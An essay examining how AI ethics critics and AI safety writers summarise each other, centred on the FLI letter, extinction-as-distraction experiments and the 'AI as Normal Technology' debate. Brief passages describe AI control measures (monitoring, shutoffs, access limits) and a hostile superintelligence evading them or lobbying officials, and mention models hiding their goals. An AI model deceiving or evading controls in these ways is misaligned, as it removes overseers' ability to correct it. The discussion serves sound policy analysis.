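The authors were a little unfair to the letter in return. They accused FLI of a narrative in which people must "adapt" to a seemingly predetermined future. FLI's wording gives this reading some support, since it wrote about giving society "a chance to adapt" and about disruptions "that AI will cause". But FLI also wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", cited human cloning as a technology that society has paused, and asked for outside audits and "liability for AI-caused harm". Its request for a moratorium would also make little sense if it thought the future was fixed.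 The authors' criticism of the letter's omissions was stronger, since the letter contains nothing about the treatment of the workers who label data or about the use of people's writing without permission.

The FAQ also shows that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could describe the ethics critique without reducing it to one complaint. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, FLI answered "Absolutely not" and listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labor, weaponization and environmental damage. This answers the charge that FLI doesn't care about these harms, but not the charge that talk of digital minds makes it harder to hold companies responsible for them.

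### The critique beyond language models

Some of Gebru's best-known work is not about chatbots. The podcast Reimagining lists *Gender Shades*, her 2018 paper with Joy Buolamwini on differences in the accuracy of commercial gender classification software. It also lists a 2020 paper with Eun Seo Jo on what people who collect data for machine learning could learn from archives. These papers are about measuring a product's errors and keeping track of its data, which people can do whether or not the product is intelligent.

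Bias is only part of the critique. In testimony to the US Senate, Mitchell (2024) described trying to get Google to think through how a technology might develop and what harm it might do. She found this hard to make standard practice because employees earned promotions and raises by launching as much as possible. A better dataset would not change those incentives, and her complaint would apply equally to a company building superintelligence.

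Other critics object to who makes the decisions about AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said that the spread of AI is pushing down wages and harming the environment. She wants the public to have a voice "in whether and under what conditions this technology gets used". Suppose an employer introduces a scheduling system that treats every group of workers equally but cuts everyone's pay. The system would pass a test for bias, but Myers West would still object to it. "They only care about bias" is therefore a false summary of these critics' views.

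AI ethics critics also make an argument about evidence. In a 2023 statement, the executive committee of FAccT, the field's main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, wrote that years of research already show how to "design, audit, or resist AI systems". More than 250 members of the FAccT community signed it. Hanna and Bender likewise argued in Scientific American for policy based on "solid research" into how the technology hurts people, citing the intensified policing of Black and Indigenous families as an example. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* records the other half of this argument, that AI safety writers don't explain how AI would come to threaten humanity, compare it misleadingly to nuclear weapons, and state their conclusions without uncertainty.

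This is a disagreement about standards of proof, and a safety writer can contest the critics' standard. Audits can show that a system has already hurt people, but they are much less useful for assessing dangers from systems nobody has built. Still, the reply has to address the argument about evidence, not just point out that extinction would be worse than biased software.

### Summaries that leave most of this out

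The best-known case is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI. When a CNN interviewer asked him about Gebru's critique, he said she and her colleagues had "rather different concerns from mine". According to West Hawaii Today (2023), he added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

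Margaret Mitchell replied in Fortune (2023) that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, called it "stunning" that someone would say this about harms happening now, mostly to long-marginalized people (Hasnain, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*). In the same interview, which Fast Company Middle East also carried, she argued that women, particularly Black women, had raised "the most grounded and materially-specific concerns" and had been easy to ignore.

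Hinton ranked Gebru's concerns on CNN but attributed no particular view to her, so he can't have misstated one. If "existentially" means "as a threat to humanity's existence", his remark is also close to a truism, since Gebru never claimed that biased software would end the species. But he dismissed her critique without describing it, so a viewer who knew nothing about Gebru would have learned only that he considered her concerns smaller. On another occasion he did say that bias and discrimination need urgent attention. A coalition letter hosted by Free Press went too far in the other direction by rejecting "the premise that only wealthy white men get to" decide such things, since Hinton had said nothing like that on CNN.

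*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that defends attention to existential risk, is a better example of a written summary. According to the paper, some critics "want to push it aside, or into the distant future" in favor of conversations about immediate risks. It cites a 2023 Nature editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The summary is fair to Nature's editors, who did tell people to stop talking about it, and it is not a hollow man because it names its opponent. But the editorial is a poor stand-in for the ethics critique as a whole, since objections to its headline don't answer Mitchell on incentives or Myers West on who decides. Using the editorial to dismiss those arguments too would be a weak man.

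"They only care about bias" is harder to attribute to a particular safety writer. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes a stereotype of the ethics camp that goes beyond bias to include power, mistreated workers and the environment. The same piece reports that people on the safety side have called the critics' concerns "dumb" or explained them as a fight over status, but it withholds the reference for the "dumb" remark to protect individuals. An accusation against unnamed safety writers may also target a view nobody holds, so "they only care about bias" shouldn't count as a documented misstatement until someone supplies a name and a quotation.

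Omission is easier to document than misstatement. Kelsey Piper's and Scott Alexander's essays on language models don't mention the critics' concerns about labor or power.

### Who says extinction talk is a distraction

Some AI ethics critics do make the distraction claim that AI safety writers attribute to them. Emily Bender and her "Stochastic Parrots" coauthors wrote in a 2023 statement that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said in June 2023 that the science-fiction story distracts from problems people could start working on today. Bender still makes a version of the claim. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports her view that companies use frightening claims about their products to draw attention away from environmental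 destruction and the exploitation of workers.

Writers are therefore right to report that these critics call extinction talk a distraction, but wrong to present this as their only argument or to be vague about what they think it distracts from. Myers West's comments on the pause letter show why. As the AI Now Institute records, she said that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She also warned that Google and Microsoft were about to dominate the market, that many creative workers might lose their jobs and that companies were exaggerating what their products could do. Only one of her four points was about distraction, and it concerned what governments do rather than what newspaper readers worry about.

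There are at least three versions of the claim:

- People who hear about extinction become less worried about present harms.
- Regulators, lawmakers and funders spend less time and money on present harms. Buolamwini argued this in October 2023, when she said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislative attention.
- Talk of uncontrollable machines makes companies look less responsible for what they sell. This is the version in the DAIR statement.

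They can come apart. The public might stay just as worried about bias while a ministry moves its staff to work on catastrophic risk.

### What the experiments tested

The best evidence concerns the first version. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, and nobody took part in more than one.

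Participants in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

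The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings, with adjusted p-values in parentheses. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested many hypotheses, and a few results were likely to look significant by chance.

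| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (0.00) | not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven results suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, but the adjusted p-value was just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The effect did not appear again in the larger third study. In the first study, which had the clearest result, reading about extinction instead made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm too. Participants in the third study also rated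 immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about months of news coverage, because participants read the headlines and rated the risks in the same survey. Rating scales also don't force a choice. Someone can rate both dangers an eight, but a legislator with time for one bill has to pick. The article's title is broader than its experiments support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of attention to present problems.

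Another study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), suggests that extinction doesn't compete strongly for the public's attention. It tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that, in every demographic group, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people and existential risk had the least. But a message that doesn't mobilize the public can still persuade a minister or a foundation.

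So a safety writer can cite Hoes and Gilardi against someone who says that extinction stories make the public indifferent to present harms. But their experiments don't refute Myers West, who was talking about regulation and enforcement. They don't refute the DAIR statement either, because they didn't measure whom people hold responsible when AI does harm.

Funding and policy in 2023 give mixed evidence on the second version. In August, months after the extinction warnings filled the news, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to DAIR. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The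 organizers said existing international and domestic processes were better suited to the other harms. None of this shows what funders and governments would have done if the extinction warnings hadn't made the news.

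## "AI as Normal Technology" summarized without its premises

The dispute over Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is about a chain of reasoning, whereas the disputes over "Stochastic Parrots" were about a phrase and a footnote. The AI Futures Project summarized and criticized the essay a few months after it appeared. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor responded that this critique, which they attribute to Scott Alexander, "mostly talks past us". They have a good case on four of the five points below. On most of those four, though, the AI Futures Project also made an argument that still stands when the essay is summarized correctly.

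### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. A better AI model changes very little by itself. Somebody has to build a product with it, people have to learn to use the product, and organizations and laws often have to change before the benefits or harms become large. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example for each of four stages of this process. The essay and the AI as Normal Technology newsletter explain what slows those stages.

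1. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Computing power is expensive, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. For decades most of them neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's AI.
2. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an AI code editor. A model that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell, and improving it can take practice in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but that took over two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous.
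3. In early adoption, individuals try the product, for example to create simple apps of their own. They have to change their habits first. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.
4. In adaptation, firms, professions and laws reorganize around the technology. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

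Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was meant to provide.

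Narayanan and Kapoor's other main premise is that human ability comes mostly from knowledge and tools, and they count AI among the tools. They infer this from the fact that people today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can do vastly more. They therefore compare an AI system with people who use AI, not with an unaided brain. They expect AI to greatly outperform such people at only a few real-world tasks, as it did in chess, where fast calculation decides the game. They don't expect this in forecasting world events or in persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think much of the error in these tasks is irreducible, meaning that it comes from chance and no amount of thinking would remove it.

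"AI as Normal Technology" also discusses power, the ability to change one's environment, in preference to intelligence. It accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. It argues that the danger is a capable system also acquiring power, and proposes to prevent this with audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and tight limits on what each system can access. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful for now, but expects them to fail against a much more capable AI whose goals conflict with people's.

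### Five summaries beside the originals

| Subject | Narayanan and Kapoor's essay | AI Futures Project's version | Narayanan and Kapoor in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Slow "in high-consequence tasks"; elsewhere, slower than most accounts suggest | People may take decades "to be willing to use AI" | Many people in risky fields use AI, mostly for mundane tasks |
| Limits to progress | AI must learn many jobs through slow, costly trials in the real world | The argument "reduces to an assumption" about data efficiency | Many of the limits are "external to those systems" |
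| Forecasting | AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools | Evolution on the savanna had no reason to perfect human forecasting | Human ability rests on tools and keeps improving |
| Future AI | "Far more advanced than it is today" | "Minimally-intelligent and unagentic" | The thesis holds even if AI improves itself |
| Superintelligence | "Incoherent as usually conceptualized" | "Somewhere between meaningless and impossible" | "Incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined" |

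The AI Futures Project's heading on diffusion, which dropped the words "in high-consequence tasks", was a loose paraphrase. The sentence under it goes further, attributing to Narayanan and Kapoor the view that people will be too worried about safety to use AI for a very long time, perhaps decades. This makes fear the only cause of delay and turns a claim about slow diffusion into one about whether people will use AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor had reported that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, so they can't have thought people were unwilling. Their point was that most of these people used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Outside risky fields, they blamed habits and organizations for the delay, not fear.

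Much of the AI Futures Project's evidence concerns whether people are willing to use AI. In one study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% said they used it daily or several times a week. Millions of people kept asking the chatbot Grok factual questions even after it called itself "MechaHitler" following an update. This is good evidence that the public is not too frightened to use AI, but it is weaker evidence against the essay, because a lawyer who uses AI to tidy up an email has not given it a high-consequence task.

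One of the project's arguments does count against the original essay. It holds that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals, while the boldest users will set the pace. The users who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models, so most of the usual barriers hardly apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that their essay leaves out the military. If a few bold users can change the world before everyone else catches up, delays by cautious organizations such as insurers won't help much.

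The AI Futures Project wrote that the argument that decade-long feedback loops limit progress rests on the assumption that AI will never learn from fewer examples than it needs now, or at least never from fewer than a human needs. It argued that the two decades self-driving cars took can't be a law of nature, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

Data efficiency matters, since a car that learned to drive as quickly as a teenager would need far fewer miles on public roads. But *AI as Normal Technology* lists other limits that data efficiency doesn't remove. Much of what an organization knows isn't written down. People and companies may refuse to share private data. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, and society will limit how many of those are allowed. If a drug's benefits take five years to appear, the trial takes five years, however quickly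 an AI can analyze the results.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra got a better summary by checking her understanding with Narayanan. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, she described the speed limit to him as she understood it: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while a system's bugs are worked out. He called this "mostly correct" and added that the learning often has to happen "within real organizations doing real tasks".

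The AI Futures Project does address outside limits elsewhere in its reply. It accepts that companies face more barriers where they have to build robots and refit factories, and suggests that a superintelligence could overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. This answers Narayanan and Kapoor's actual argument, although it assumes the kind of superintelligence that they consider incoherent or impossible.

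The project also misreports what "AI as Normal Technology" says about the pace of AI research. According to the project, the paper admits that research is going very fast "by all metrics" and objects only that the field might one day become conformist. The paper actually says that the number of papers is growing exponentially, but that it is "not clear how this increase in volume translates to progress". It also suggests that conformity might already be a problem. The mistake barely weakens the project's counterargument, because the project also cites measurements of algorithmic progress by the research group Epoch, which don't depend on counting papers.

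For the AI Futures Project, the central question is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI in a repeating loop. It correctly observes that this is a side issue for Narayanan and Kapoor. They think their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because the delays come at later stages. In a post in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they deny that self-improvement is a crux for them, meaning a point on which their conclusion depends. But they concede in a footnote to the same post that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The footnote suggests that self-improvement is partly a crux for them, so Alexander had good reason to press them on it.

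Narayanan and Kapoor's own description of self-improvement doesn't fit the AI Futures Project's forecasts either. They expected a gradual increase in automated research rather than "a singular, discontinuous moment". The project replied that it forecasts very rapid growth, not such a moment, and that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too but nobody would want to ski down it. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't misread *AI 2027*, which came out only two weeks before their essay and wasn't its subject. But an argument against a sudden leap doesn't answer a forecast of very rapid, continuous growth.

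Narayanan and Kapoor consider the exchange about forecasting the best illustration of how the two sides misunderstand each other. The AI Futures Project pointed out that nothing on the African savanna rewarded people for scoring well in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think evolution brought humans to the limit of forecasting ability. This would be a good reply to someone who thought the human brain was perfectly built for forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor had titled a whole section "Human ability is not constrained by biology". They asked whether Alexander thought they expected a time traveler from the savanna to predict elections.

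Besides the savanna argument, the project gave a short history of forecasting. Someone looking for the best possible forecasters in 1980 would have picked professional pundits. In 2010 they would have picked individual superforecasters, people with exceptional track records, and in 2020 teams of them. Better methods and tools surpassed each apparent limit. Because this history is about tools rather than brains, Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't dismiss it as biology. They answered that improving human performance is central to their thesis, since better tools also help humans compete with AI.

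The essay's wording was partly responsible for this confusion. In discussing irreducible error, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that human performance is "essentially near that limit", which suggests that the limit is fixed. They didn't explain until September that it moves as data and training improve. They were comparing people with AI, and they think trained people using fairly simple software can get almost as much out of the same data as a powerful AI can. The history doesn't refute this, because it compares humans with earlier humans. The AI Futures Project came closer in a footnote. It conceded that the limit could lie "exactly where we are now" but said that Narayanan and Kapoor hadn't provided much evidence either way.

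The least accurate of the five summaries is the AI Futures Project's, which agreed that control might work indefinitely in Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario, "where AI remains minimally-intelligent and unagentic". In their scenario, AI is far more advanced than it is today, and people spend a growing share of their working time supervising it. The project quoted their "far more advanced" sentence later in the same reply. "Unagentic" is also wrong, since several of the control methods in the essay are for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor did not respond to this phrase in September, but they repeated that their argument covers AI that improves itself.

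The error weakens the comparison that follows it. The project likens a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. A good password will stop an ordinary hacker, but Mossad will find another way. Mossad is dangerous partly because it has a government's money, staff and weapons, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose keeping a capable AI from acquiring that kind of power. Their critics need to show that a very capable AI would acquire it anyway. The AI Futures Project believes it would, but it doesn't address this dispute when it describes the AI in Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario as unintelligent.

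The phrase has some basis, since Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them, and they say that control is much easier if they are right. Such AI would still be far from minimally intelligent, though it may not impress someone who expects machines to become as superior to humans as humans are to mice.

The summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's view on superintelligence, by contrast, is fair. Their September wording nearly matches the project's heading. The project also answered this view, using a half-joking 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human because size, like intelligence, is not well defined. It is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than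 Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a superintelligent machine, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still insist on comparing the machine with people who have AI of their own.

### Long quotations and labeled guesses

The AI Futures Project introduces nearly every criticism, including the one on diffusion, with a long quotation from the essay, so its readers could have found most of these errors without opening another page.

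It also labels some of its guesses, so these attribute views to Narayanan and Kapoor only provisionally and are hardly straw men. After failing to get dates from the two, its writers inferred a delay of 50 to 100 years from the essay's comparison of the future to the interval between industrialization and electrification. They added, "This is our guess at their position, not a real estimate they've made." On the essay's category of "speculative" risk, they likewise said that Narayanan and Kapoor made no explicit recommendation and that the policy advice was the writers' own interpretation.

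The label doesn't cover everything, though. The guess about dates appears under the heading "That we shouldn't prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate". Narayanan and Kapoor saw no use in *imagining* a world beyond the one they described, but they did recommend early warning systems and told policymakers to be ready to change course if AI developed differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the reply as a good-faith effort. The project called them "honorable foils" and about 75% allies, and nothing in its errors suggests it meant to mislead.

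### What the authors contributed to the confusion

Even friendly readers had trouble with the word "normal". A sympathetic reviewer at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, thought the title was a good catchphrase but predicted it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader described an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee company heads handing most of their big decisions to AI. The reader thought such systems would have to be close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly everything people can, and asked how anyone could call that normal. Someone replied that the title probably was a misnomer. This careful reader took Narayanan to be predicting nearly human machines, while the AI Futures Project thought he and Kapoor were predicting barely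 intelligent ones.

In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but said it wouldn't have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. They added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also made their view easier to misstate by refusing to give dates. They speak of decades, and when people ask what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. They won't describe 2035 or 2045, because they think detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already think as the AI Futures Project does, and that human choices could still lead to very different futures. That position is reasonable, but critics have to guess when they expect trouble, and Narayanan and Kapoor share the blame when the guess is wrong.

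Narayanan and Kapoor describe their normal technology thesis as "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim". Its core idea is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. Few people would object to that. But Narayanan and Kapoor also make strong claims: that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, that controlling AI without aligning its goals isn't especially hard, and that AI won't do much better than trained forecasters. Critics who attack these claims can be told that the thesis is weaker, while readers who accept the weak thesis may feel committed to the strong claims too. Narayanan and Kapoor encourage that impression by writing that anyone who shares their view of cause and effect "subscribe[s]" to the normal technology thesis.

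*A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, a post on LessWrong, gives another reason why summarizers struggle. Its author found it surprisingly difficult to reduce Narayanan's side of the Asterisk discussion to statements that could each stand alone. Narayanan seemed to expect listeners to take each remark in the context of the others. When remarks depend on each other in this way, a summarizer who drops a premise can change the meaning of a conclusion even while quoting it exactly.

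A summary of "AI as Normal Technology" can be both brief and accurate. In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman set out to identify the assumptions that lead Narayanan and Kapoor to expect slow change. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) explained within a few lines that the essay groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet, and does not call it boring or unimportant. That explanation is enough to prevent the most common misunderstanding.

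### Later readings

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, called Alexander's reply "grumpy" and wrote that the debate was about "speed and shoggoths". Shoggoths are monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their masters, and AI engineers borrowed the name for language models that might hide their own goals behind a friendly surface. Farrell's two questions are therefore how soon AI will have large effects and whether it will pursue a dangerous agenda. They fit the exchange well, since the disagreements about diffusion and self-improvement concern the first question and the disagreement about control concerns the second.

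Farrell's description of the reply as "grumpy" is only half fair. He quotes nothing from the reply to support it, and the reply compliments Narayanan and Kapoor, but it also ends with an appendix of complaints titled "Random Gripes". Farrell isn't a neutral observer, since he discloses that he has a paper in the same series as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and they thank him as a participant in the workshop where they discussed it. But he thinks both camps leave out AI's resemblance to markets and bureaucracies, which are vast systems that process information and reshape the societies that use them. He also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences.

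The 2026 post *AI is not normal technology* makes some of the same criticisms as the AI Futures Project. Its author found the earlier reply only after publishing the first version, so the overlap is some evidence that *AI as Normal Technology* itself prompts these criticisms. The post doesn't repeat any of the four faulty summaries from 2025 unchanged. Its author accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about slow diffusion, but argues that this would not make AI normal. The author also correctly reports that they expect capabilities to increase indefinitely, but argues that the rest of their essay shows they don't believe it.

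The post also wrongly accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of rejecting superintelligence "by denying that such a thing as intelligence exists". They say that intelligence is poorly defined as a comparison between species and can't be measured on a single scale, but they also discuss what is special about human intelligence. The post then objects that they treat every catastrophic risk as a matter of AI going rogue, and names engineered pathogens as the most concrete danger. But *AI as Normal Technology* discusses misuse separately. It calls the risk of bioweapons real and recommends screening purchases of dangerous materials, though a reader may find that inadequate.

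The post's best objection does not depend on misreading Narayanan and Kapoor. If every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it, then AI can never surpass those people, so the post's author calls the claim that it won't "approximately true by construction". This objection applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's general claim that AI won't be more intelligent than people acting with AI, but not to their prediction about forecasting, where they limit the people to simple automated tools.

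Thompson accepted that AI would change the labor market slowly, but he feared its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons and thought this justified extraordinary action by governments. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* that their case on misuse rests on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. They said it had never rested on slow diffusion, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. With that clarified, they spent the essay on the costs of emergency powers and of restrictions on AI companies, where they and Thompson actually disagree.

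### How the predictions stand in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still held in mid-2026, but only narrowly. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander returned to forecasting without using the savanna example. He doesn't mention Narayanan and Kapoor, but like them he asks how much forecasting error can't be removed. He uses a rough scale on which the average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

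| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0 |
| Combined judgment of a crowd | 25 |
| Best AI forecasting system | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in ideal conditions | 40 to 50 |

Alexander warns that he partly guessed these numbers. They put AI above the crowd but below the trained people in the prediction, and further below a good team. The gap is closing, and according to *AI is not normal technology*, the Forecasting Research Institute's latest projection has AI matching superforecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute the prediction, which was that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* them.

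Whether AI will go far beyond the best humans depends on how much room for improvement remains. A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-authored supports Narayanan and Kapoor. It found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for sports and 6% for movie revenues. Alexander answers that sports leagues work hard to keep results unpredictable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professionals improve on blind guessing by about three times as much as the markets did in sports. Alexander gives 70–30 odds that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

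Alexander's three rough estimates of AI's eventual forecasting ceiling are 56, 65 and 85. He calculates that if a betting market gave an event a 50% chance and the event then happened, an AI at those ceilings would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, respectively. Alexander would find even the smallest of these improvements exciting, but someone else might reasonably call it marginal. Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large a lead would count as meaningful, though they admitted that their predictions needed more precise wording.

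The persuasion prediction remains largely untested. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But Narayanan and Kapoor were talking about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. They had already raised this objection to an earlier evaluation, in which people risked at most small sums such as a £20 bonus. The post also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots. Those cases involve the highest possible stakes, but they can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled human manipulator.

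The broader expectation in "AI as Normal Technology", that AI would far outstrip people at relatively few real-world tasks, has become harder to defend. The post cites new mathematical proofs and the AI system AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures with about 90% accuracy where earlier methods had stalled at around 40%. AI has since settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Fast calculation helps with such problems, but mathematicians had decades to work on them, so lack of time is a poor explanation for their failure.

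Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation of slow economic change still looked sound in spring 2026. They report that Thompson accepted it because economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. These figures can't test the narrower forecast about high-consequence tasks, because they don't show which tasks people hand over to AI.

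National figures are also a poor guide to the bold users whom the AI Futures Project considers decisive. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. By May 2026, according to *AI is not normal technology*, the programming tool Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. People still direct that work, so the self-improvement loop has not closed, but "nowhere close" is no longer a good description. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if the loop does close.

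## "The risk cannot be estimated" read as "there is no risk"

The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor also warns against assuming that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were safe. Two years earlier, Scott Alexander had accused the economist Tyler Cowen of the same mistake, which he named the safe uncertainty fallacy. It is a mistake, but a critic who says nobody can estimate the risk from AI hasn't necessarily made it.

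### Unknown, unlikely and worth acting on

Suppose an engineer says she can't tell how likely an old, uninspected bridge is to collapse. She is describing what she knows, not estimating that the bridge will almost certainly hold. She might advise keeping trucks off it until she has looked underneath, which fits her ignorance better than it would fit that reassuring estimate. Her advice also depends on the alternatives. If a flood is coming and the bridge is the only way out, she may tell everyone to cross without thinking the bridge any safer.

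Numbers make the difference clearer. Imagine that experts can say only that some catastrophe has between a 0.01% and a 10% chance of happening, and that it would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the death toll, could then be anything from 100 to 100,000. A government can afford one of three measures:

- A restriction on the technology halves the risk but costs 1,000 lives by delaying new medicines.
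- A hospital program saves 300 people from ordinary illnesses and does nothing about the catastrophe.
- An emergency program saves 250 people in ordinary disasters and also cuts the risk of the catastrophe by a tenth.

The table gives the expected number of lives each measure saves, after subtracting any it costs.

| Measure | Risk of zero | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 1.45% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
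| Restriction | −1,000 | −950 | 6,250 | 49,000 |
| Hospital program | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Emergency program | 250 | 260 | 1,700 | 10,250 |

Someone who wants the best expected result needs a single figure for the risk, so they have to decide how likely each part of the range is. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%, so that the risk is as likely to be between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 1% and 10%, the average is (10% − 0.01%) / ln(1,000), or about 1.45%. At that figure the restriction is the best choice. But the average is a poor summary of the range, because on the same assumption the risk is as likely to be below 0.32% as above it. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

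A worst-case planner assumes a 10% risk and also chooses the restriction. This planner would choose it even if it caused 39,000 deaths. That would be a terrible choice if the true risk were 0.01%, because the restriction would then save only 50 lives.

A planner who wants resilience looks for policies that help across many outcomes, and would choose the emergency program. Within the range, it saves at worst 40 fewer people than the hospital program and at best almost 10,000 more. The hospital program is best only if the risk is zero or very small. None of the three approaches recommends it, even though nobody in the example knows the probability.

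### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

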